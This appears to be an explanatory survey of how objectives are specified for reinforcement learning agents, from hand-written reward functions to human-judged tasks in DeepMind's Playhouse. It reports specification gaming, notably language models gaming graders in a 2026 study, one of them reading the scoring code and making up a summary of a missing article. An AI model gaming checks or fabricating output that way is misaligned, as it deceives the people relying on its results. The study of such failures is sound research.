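# Specifying objectives for open-ended agents through human-proposed tasks and subjective judgement

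## Reward functions, open-ended instructions and human judgement

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated house or a web browser, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever led to more reward. The reward normally comes from a reward function, which is code that scores what the agent does. This method has produced agents that beat world-class players at games like chess, where a short rule captures what people want. Writing a reward function is harder for an agent that people can ask to do almost anything, because nobody can list all the requests in advance, and for many of them nobody knows how to write code that recognises success. One alternative is to let people invent the tasks and judge the results, and to train the agent on their judgements.

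A thermostat shows the ordinary arrangement. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its way of acting on what it observes, for instance "heater on below 70°F". In general a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

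r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r is the reward function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything the owner of the thermostat wants fits into one line of code.

### Asking for a cup

Suppose someone asks an agent to set a cup down near them. The example comes from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained agents to follow spoken-style requests in a simulated house. The policy has to turn camera images and a sentence into movements. What should the reward function be?

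A programmer might start with a reward of 1 if the cup comes to rest within half a metre of the speaker and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, a cup on the floor behind the speaker's chair or on its side in a puddle of tea counts as a success. A cup sixty centimetres away, at the near edge of a wide table, counts as a failure, though most people would be content with it. The programmer can add conditions (upright, within reach, on a surface), but the meaning of "near" depends on the situation. For someone in bed it means on the bedside table, and for someone setting a table for eight it means beside the right plate. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives a similar example, "Put the ball close to the box", where a ball inside the box is as close as it can get but is probably not what the speaker wanted.

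The wording of a request also varies. "Could I have that mug over here?" and "bring me my tea" may be the same request. The cup could go to the left or the right, on the table or on a stool, and still satisfy it. The colour of the cup does not matter unless the speaker asks for the blue one, so which details are irrelevant depends on the wording. A reward function that handled all this would cover only one request, and the next might be a question about what is in the kitchen. Open-ended instructions are requests of this kind, made in ordinary language and drawn from a range too wide to list.

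Imitation learning avoids the rule. Researchers record people fetching cups for one another and train a policy to predict, from what the person saw at each moment, what the person did next; the simplest version is behavioural cloning. No one has to define "near", because the recordings already reflect what people mean by it. But the method gives every moment equal weight, whether the demonstrator is crossing the room or letting go of the cup, and DeepMind found that its imitation-trained agents did not reliably take shortcuts or handle objects better than an average human player. Imitation also needs someone who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which people can hardly use to demonstrate a task. Imitation is still a useful start, since an agent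 without it moves at random and does nothing that a person could usefully judge.

### The boat that never finished the race

Hand-written reward rules are risky because training reinforces behaviour that scores well, even when it isn't what the programmer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players generally try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way round the course and never finished the race, yet its score averaged 20 percent above that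 of human players.

DeepMind (2020) blamed the boat's circling in the game CoastRunners on reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps on the way to a goal as well as the goal itself. Shaping speeds up learning but can change which policy is best. Leaving the discount γ aside, it doesn't change the best policy if each extra reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, because a boat that returns to its starting point then loses the extra reward it gained. The targets in the game's lagoon didn't meet this condition, since they gave new points on every lap.

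Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming, which DeepMind defines as satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The fault can lie in the description of the goal as easily as in the reward shaping. One agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and received a bonus once the bottom face of the red block was above a certain height, so it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

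Language models also game their instructions. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested frontier models from 2025 in eight settings where unintended behaviour could earn a high score. Every model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In one setting, the model had to summarise articles, but one file was empty and the scoring program checked only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and made up a summary of the missing article. The settings deliberately made gaming easy, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. A more telling comparison covers four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version gamed its instructions 32 to 170 percent more often. Some of that increase may reflect greater competence, since the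 earlier models sometimes failed to get far enough to cheat.

Anyone watching the boat for half a minute would have seen that it was circling instead of racing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped this.

### Choosing the task and judging the result

A game score defines both what the agent should pursue and what counts as having done it. When people make requests, these become separate questions. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) reflects this division by defining a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. If someone asks an agent to bring a cup nearer, z could be an encoding of the sentence, and R would determine whether the cup is near enough. Engineers usually supply both.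 Colas and colleagues want agents to supply both for themselves, whereas the approach discussed here relies on people to supply them.

Another choice is who sets the tasks and who judges the results. A researcher can write a fixed list of tasks, or users can bring their own, which at least guarantees that somebody wanted the task done. Hired participants can invent as many tasks as training needs, and an AI model can learn from their requests and produce more. Any of these four can also judge, and the judge need not be the setter, the one who proposed the task. For a Minecraft competition, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote the four task descriptions themselves and paid contractors to judge videos of the solvers, the agents attempting the tasks. A user who asks an assistant for a cup both sets the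 task and judges the result. That user knows what they meant by a word like "near", whereas a contractor who watches the recording later has to guess.

Whether setting a task or judging the result is harder depends on the field. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, contrasts mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check but good new problems are scarce, with creative writing and health care, where anyone can pose a challenging task but verification takes expertise or taste. The cup example fits neither group well, because anyone can ask for the cup and anyone in the room can see whether it arrived, but there is no code to check this.

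### Forms of verdict and the Bradley-Terry formula

The simplest way to judge an attempt at the cup task is as a success or failure. A judge could instead give it a score, say 7 out of 10. The judge could also mark progress at particular moments in the attempt, positive when the agent picks up the cup and negative when it drops it. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two attempts and picks the better one.

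People give scores inconsistently, although scores seem to carry the most information of these forms of feedback. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), human scores tend to be poorly calibrated, differ more between judges than comparisons do, and shift with the order in which judges see the examples. Comparisons, however, favour policies with a high median performance over those with a high average. They record which attempt was better but not by how much, so a rare disaster counts the same as any other loss. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than scores. When they replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward, comparisons also trained simulated robots much better than scores did, though on Atari games neither was consistently better.

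The Interactive Agents Team judged that two free-form episodes were too different for people to rank, because each had its own rooms, dialogue and tasks. They asked people to mark progress instead, and treated a positive mark between two moments as a preference for the later one.

Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get them from comparisons is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each attempt has a utility U, and that

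P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(U(A) − U(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose attempt A leaves the cup at the speaker's elbow and has utility 2, while attempt B leaves it at the far end of the table and has utility 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and its sigmoid is 0.82, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 82 times in 100. Equal utilities give an even chance. The gap between two players' chess ratings gives the odds of a win in much the same way.

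In practice nobody knows the utilities, so a neural network called the reward model estimates them. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the human choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B, so a choice the network rated unlikely changes it much more. The trained network then serves as the reward function.

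The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a comparison between two bad outcomes, such as two cups smashed on the floor, still produces a winner. The predicted probability approaches certainty as the difference grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 percent.

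### Early work and the assumption behind it

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a policy and an expert rank it against others. An algorithm then estimated the expert's preferences and used them to build the next candidate. Their motive was swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers chose more carefully which behaviours to show the expert, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough for two simulated test problems. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Their judges compared clips one to two seconds long and saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, with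 the researchers as judges. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a research programme, in which a reward model learns what the user wants and reinforcement learning trains an agent to achieve it. The method was applied to language models from 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. According to Lambert, most new work on training now uses rewards from automatic checks of mathematics and code.

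Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If both assumptions hold, people can train agents to do what they cannot do themselves, as the judges of the backflip did. Leike and colleagues noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much knowledge as answering it, but they expected evaluation to be easier again when the user also asks for an explanation.

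People often confuse this assumption with another, that judging an outcome is easier than defining success in advance. Recent evidence for the second is fairly strong, at least for language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models that were good at judging whether a program was correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, often because the models invented requirements that weren't in the task. When the prompt already contained a compact rule, the same models turned it into code almost perfectly. Such a rule exists for the thermostat but not for the cup. The models wrote their tests in a single attempt, without extended reasoning, and people might do better.

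Results comparing judging with doing are more mixed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had 195 people solve school mathematics problems and grade other solutions. Participants solved 81 percent of the problems correctly. They graded 83 percent of sound solutions correctly, but only 75 percent of those that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and they did little better than chance when a step was missing. They were faster at grading than at solving, but no more accurate. The AI models in the study solved nearly all the problems but were much worse at spotting the faulty reasoning.

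Even the saving in time may disappear on larger tasks. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's logic, and that the gap grows as tasks get more complex. The paper gives no measurements, but the argument is plausible wherever a result can look right and be wrong. For example, people can easily see whether they got the cup they asked for, but if they asked for a program, they may see only that it ran.

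## Studies of people and language models writing reward functions

The score that misdirected the CoastRunners boat came from a game written for human players. Several studies have tested whether researchers do better when they design a reward for their own agent, knowing what they want it to do, and the results are not encouraging.

### Driving rewards checked by arithmetic

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely, in most cases writing to the authors for missing details. Without training any agents, they calculated the total reward each function would give to a few drives that almost anyone would rank the same way. These included one in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its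 parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. A function that gives reward for every metre travelled and deducts a fixed amount for a collision will do this whenever the deduction is smaller than the reward for half a journey.

The remaining two failed a stricter check, which concerns how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose that a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway costs 40. Driving and staying parked are worth the same on average when the chance p of a safe arrival satisfies

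10p − 40(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.8. The best policy under this reward is to set out even if one trip in five ends in a crash, or one crash every 45 kilometres (four full trips and one half trip). Knox and colleagues worked out this distance for all nine reward functions and compared it with American accident figures. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would favour driving at 2,000 times that teenager's crash rate. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

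A practical argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that loses heavily for every early crash may learn to stay parked and never get the experience it needs to drive well. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as the driving improves, provided the designer keeps this temporary reward separate from the true one. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used reward shaping, and none of the eight described such a separation. Of all 19 publications, 13 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

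Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose some terms, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. This may be why the review found no flaw as blatant as the circling boat, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the weights. But trial and error catches only the flaws that appear in the designer's own tests, with the learning algorithm used in those tests.

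### Overfitting and the habit of rating moments

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They used a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step except just after eating, and it can eat only if it is at the food and isn't thirsty. On each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

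A reward function is overfit when it works well with the algorithm and settings on which the designer tried it, but badly elsewhere. More exactly, let M(r, D) be the average true score, here the number of steps without hunger, of agents trained on reward r with the algorithms and settings in D. Then r₁ is overfit to a narrow set D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

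for the wider set D. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked these by true score, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The two rankings had almost nothing to do with each other. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, lay between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function gave agents about 94,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training when the discount γ was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm did much the same. Among 107 rewards that human experts had written, only one pair of algorithms out of six produced rankings with a correlation above 0.2.

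The experts were 30 people from four American research universities, mostly doctoral students, with some advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. Success in the game can be written as a one-line rule that gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that rule, yet 97 percent of the participants added rewards for other things. Of the submitted reward functions, 83 percent made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded one that did substantially better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them discarded a reward function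 that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger and submitted one that produced about 1,000.

The main cause of the invalid rewards was a habit of thought. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, but 83 percent of the participants set the numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and that thirst was worse than hunger. The resulting rewards per step were:

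| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

This reward ranks situations sensibly, but when food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Suppose the agent walks to the food and is lucky enough to eat for ten steps before it gets thirsty again. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the walk and 10 from eating. It then loses 0.35 when it gets thirsty and another 9 walking back both hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.35 over 29 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 8.7 over the same 29 steps.

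Only about 30 percent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for this situation and failed when the food was far away, though it is unclear from the paper whether the comment or the reward function came first. The participants had only an hour, and most of these experts were students. But the game was far simpler than any task people would give a household robot, and the participants knew exactly how the researchers would measure success.

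### A written reward as evidence

A reward that works in one layout and fails in another still carries information about what its designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already proposed that an agent treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's true objective, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay on dirt paths rather than grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it.

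The method rests on an assumption about designers, that they tend to write rewards which lead to good behaviour in the environment where they test them. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward, test environment) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, according to the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then turns this round and gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the one that Alice wrote.

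Two candidates for Alice's true reward might be identical except that one gives no penalty for crossing lava and the other gives a penalty of 100. Her test environment had no lava, so both candidates explain the reward she wrote equally well, and her leaving lava out is no reason to think it harmless. Suppose the robot must choose between a six-step route across lava and a ten-step route around it, with a penalty of 1 per step. It crosses the lava if it takes Alice's reward literally, but goes around if it plans for the worst of the plausible candidates, because the worst-case loss is 106 across the lava and 10 around it.

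In simulated maps with 5 percent lava, robots that planned in this second way entered the lava less often than literal ones, even when nothing in their sensors was labelled "lava". The advantage shrank when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that Alice had trained on dirt, grass and targets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a cautious robot will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They tested the method on simulated designers, whose mistakes were random. The results from Hungry Thirsty partly support their assumption, because most people's rewards worked in the easy layout. But rating moments instead of sums is a systematic mistake, which the formula does not account for.

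He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, made the process interactive. Their program looks for an environment that would reveal the most about the true reward and shows it to the designer, who revises the reward. They tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution on a simplified driving task. In new traffic scenes, the resulting rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations than rewards designed with scenes picked at random or by how crowded they were. However, the program has to choose from a large stock of possible scenes, and He and Dragan warn that a robot may still fail unexpectedly if the world differs drastically from that stock.

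Comparing a draft reward function with human judgements can also help people improve it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had one author watch 148 pairs of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft and choose the better attempt in each pair. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how closely a reward function's totals agree with such choices. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function. All could see the total reward their weights gave each attempt, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

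The groups were so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Still, the difference fits an earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), in which 11 people chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty and picked a good one 41 percent more often when they could see the coefficient. The result also suggests that showing people the sums is not enough to stop them from rating moments. The work was still tedious, and people made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

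Muslimani and colleagues then left out the practitioners and fitted the eight weights directly to the 148 choices. Agents trained on the result landed on the pad 70 percent of the time with a new fitting method based on the coefficient and 50 percent with the usual Bradley-Terry method, a difference that could be chance. Fitting the weights to one person's choices therefore worked about as well as using experts guided by those choices. The simulator's own hand-written reward function did better than any of these, and agents trained on it succeeded every time.

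### Language models as reward designers

The best argument for continuing to write reward functions is that language models can now write them. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short description of a task, and had it write the reward function as a program. On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. GPT-4's rewards also helped a simulated five-fingered hand learn to spin a pen. Many of its rewards had little in common with the human ones, and a few worked better despite being negatively correlated with them.

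The comparison isn't quite even. GPT-4 had up to 400 attempts per task, and the program chose among them using the same measure of success used in the final comparison. But Ma and colleagues trained all the agents with settings that suited the human-written rewards, which put GPT-4 at a disadvantage if Booth and colleagues are right about overfitting. When GPT-4 improved a human-written reward, the result was better than what people or GPT-4 produced alone on the tasks tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter, such as the distance between a hand and an object, but less good at combining them into a reward. That agrees with the Hungry Thirsty study, in which people ranked the situations sensibly but chose numbers that added up wrongly.

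Eureka is one of many methods for automating reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts 14 of these methods, including Eureka and some earlier work, into a common framework called BIRD. The paper breaks the process into five stages and follows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm has to press a button.

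First, the language model proposes eight reward functions, without access to the benchmark's own. The program checks that the code runs, and all eight pass. It then trains a separate policy on each for a million steps and evaluates them. The best policy presses the button in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none. Finally, the program selects the best reward function and gives the language model a record of how the values of its terms, such as those for reaching the button and pressing it, changed during training. The model uses this record to revise the reward function, and the next round begins.

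All eight candidates came from the same model and the same instructions, and all were valid code. Training a policy on each and counting button presses separated them. The loop therefore moves the need to recognise success from the reward function to the evaluation stage, where the benchmark supplies a reliable test for this task.

In the BIRD experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for 21 tasks, with little evidence that it gradually converged on the right reward. Over five rounds, its rewards generally got no closer to the benchmark's own, and closeness didn't predict how well the trained policies scored. Of 30 refinements taken from this literature or proposed by the researchers, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback. Most of the gains seem to come from searching widely and having a good test.

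The test can also be an AI model's judgement. In one method that the BIRD researchers developed, an AI model watches video frames of the trained policy and rates how far the policy completed the task. The search never used the benchmark score, yet the method ranked above all but one of the published methods that did. This is useful for open-ended instructions, which have no benchmark score, but the results then depend on how well the AI model judges.

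### When a high score looks wrong to people

Two of the BIRD authors also rated 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated every clip for completion (whether the agent did the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). The clips came from four sets of tasks: Meta-World, where a robot arm does things such as opening a drawer; Gym MuJoCo, where simple simulated bodies run or balance; Assistax, where a robot cares for a disabled person; and HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks and crawls.

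| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Only these two people rated anything, and both knew what the study was for. The Assistax correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. But the averages suggest that the low correlations at the bottom of the table have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place, so the benchmark's scores were based on better information than theirs. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark did,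 because the reward is given for an upright body that moves forward, and they didn't regard what they saw as walking.

In this second case the people were surely right. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75 percent of the reward that counts as success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the BIRD researchers programmed two behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned comparable rewards. This is another case of specification gaming, in a benchmark that researchers use to measure progress. In Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Such a force is hard to see on video, so people watching would not reliably have caught it either.

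The two raters agreed well about completion, with a correlation of 0.83, and less well about naturalness, at 0.54. These figures are rough because the raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. The pattern is plausible, though, since people who agree that the cup has arrived may disagree about whether the robot should have slid it across the table. A rule that checks only the outcome would miss how the robot moved the cup, and a single person's rating would reflect only that person's taste.

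Human comments can restore some of what a written reward leaves out. In the Eureka study, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid should change the way it ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty other people then compared videos, and a large majority preferred the revised runner, although it was slightly slower, to the one trained on the best automatic reward. *RDA* (2026), which introduced the video-based method that the BIRD researchers built on, separately reports how faithfully a policy follows the instruction and how often it succeeds, with an AI model as the judge. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) uses studies with human participants to check whether the behaviour matches what people specified.

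### Rewards for requests that nobody foresaw

In each of these studies, the task was fixed before anyone wrote the reward. Knox and colleagues could show that a reward was faulty because everybody agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one. Booth and colleagues could count invalid rewards because they had a correct one to compare them with. Such studies show how reward design goes wrong and give strong evidence that it often does, even when specialists work on small problems. They probably underestimate the problem, since researchers can only count errors against a standard that someone has written down.

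These experiments provide much less evidence about a robot that gets a new request every few minutes. A language model can write a reward for any sentence, but the reward is of no use until a policy has been trained on it. Each full search in the BIRD experiments trained 40 policies, which for the humanoid tasks took roughly 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. That is too slow for everyday requests such as making a cup of tea. A designer could instead write rewards for many requests in advance and train one agent on all of them, in the hope that it learns to handle requests that weren't on the list. That would depend on how well the agent generalises, and none of these experiments let a person ask a trained agent for something it hadn't been trained to do.

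## Training experiments on tasks that people invent and judge

In a series of experiments that DeepMind ran from 2020 to 2022, hundreds of participants explored a simulated house and typed whatever requests they thought of into a chat with a trained agent. Raters watched recordings and marked when the agent got closer to doing what the participant wanted. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict these marks, then used its predictions as the reward for training the agent with reinforcement learning. Nobody wrote a reward function for any of the requests. The agents were weak by today's standards, but the experiments are still the clearest test of whether people's own tasks and judgements can replace a hand-written reward function.

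### The Playhouse and its two players

DeepMind's interactive agents group built the first version of the house, called the Playroom, for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), they enlarged it into the Playhouse, a set of randomly arranged adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, full of toys and household objects. One player, the setter, looks around, thinks of a task or question and types it. The other, the solver, tries to do the task or answer the question. Each player steers a virtual robot that can walk, look around, type, and grasp, push or turn objects. An agent playing the solver sees the house as images of 96 by 72 pixels. From 2021, it learned without using the simulator's record of where things were.

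The researchers used a mixture of free-form and prompted episodes. Setters who were free to ask for anything might have kept asking for the same few things, while scripting every episode would have required the researchers to think of all the tasks themselves. In free-form episodes the setter chose the task. One setter, for example, asked the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled somewhere near the clock. In prompted episodes the setter got a cue such as "Ask the other player to hand you something" and turned it into a request that suited the room. By 2022 there were 25 such prompts and ten modifiers, one of which told the setter to use words like "not" and "isn't".

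The 2021 recordings contain almost 780,000 different instructions, each taking 39 seconds of play on average. Most are variations on a much smaller number of activities, such as fetching, lifting, arranging, counting and naming colours. The Playhouse was therefore more open-ended in wording and detail than in the kinds of things people asked for.

Even these simple requests were hard to specify in code. In one episode from 2020, a setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table and lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to it. The researchers counted this as a success, as most people would, but a program that checked whether the aeroplane had left the floor would have marked it as a failure.

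### Why imitation had to come first

An untrained agent in the Playroom almost never does what people ask, so teaching it through human judgement is very slow. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. At 39 seconds per attempt, a judge would have to watch for nearly 11 hours, on average, to see one success.

The failures teach the agent very little, because the verdict on them is always the same. The information in a success-or-failure verdict is at most

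H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the agent's success rate. For p = 0.001 this comes to 0.011 bits, and for p = 0.7 to 0.88 bits. A minute of a judge's time can therefore teach the better agent up to 77 times as much. Comparing failures with one another helps, since one useless attempt may still be slightly better than another, and Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned its backflip from such comparisons. But the DeepMind group expected this to stall early on more complicated tasks, while the judges could not yet see any difference between attempts.

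They therefore began with recordings of people playing both roles, more than 600,000 episodes of up to two minutes each. Behavioural cloning alone produced an agent that carried out about 20 percent of recorded requests, according to human raters. With cloning, a small mistake can take the agent into a situation that no recording covers, where it makes further mistakes. The researchers added training in matching images to instructions. They also trained a second network to distinguish human play from the agent's, and rewarded the agent whenever this network classified its play as human. With these additions, the agent succeeded on 57 percent of recorded requests and 59 percent of live ones. This reward still trains the agent to imitate, because it doesn't depend on whether the solver did what the setter asked.

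The 2021 agent did not use that reward. With longer episodes and a better network, it succeeded in over 70 percent of live interactions, which was 75 percent of human solvers' success rate.

Such an agent can follow some requests that never came up in training. In 2020 the researchers removed every episode that contained an orange duck, about 23,000 in all, but kept the other orange objects and the other ducks. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck, or name its colour, almost as well as one that had seen orange ducks before. But the 2021 agent could not clear a table when asked to, because nobody had used the verb "clear" in its training data, and it needed about an hour of demonstrations to learn.

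### Marks within an episode

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people acted as setters for imitation-trained agents in five-minute episodes. In some episodes, a second person watched, took over the agent's robot when it was failing, completed the task and handed back control. Raters then reviewed the recordings, skipping back and forth freely, and marked moments of progress or regression. If a setter asked for an orange duck to be moved to the bedroom shelf, raters were to mark progress when the solver picked up the duck, when it entered the bedroom and when it put the duck on the shelf. They were to mark regression when it picked up something else, entered the wrong room or knocked things over. They also marked whether each of the solver's remarks was relevant and correct. A sensible question, such as which of two balls the setter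 meant, counted as progress.

The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 marks per episode. The episodes total some 30,000 hours of play. Most had only one rater (the average was 1.2), so the marks must contain a fair amount of individual opinion. When several people judged the same human solvers in 2020, a single verdict matched the majority's 88 percent of the time, even though they were only choosing between success and failure.

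Comparisons between two attempts had worked for Christiano and colleagues, but the Playhouse researchers collected marks within single episodes because free-form episodes differ too much to compare. In one the agent might make a bed, and in another it might answer a question about bananas. The researchers could have reset the house and had the agent try the same request twice, but a robot in a real kitchen can't easily do that, and long interactions diverge even from the same start. Two moments in one episode are easier to compare because they share the house, the setter and usually the request. For example, a rater who sees a duck fall off the shelf can tell at once that things were better a second earlier.

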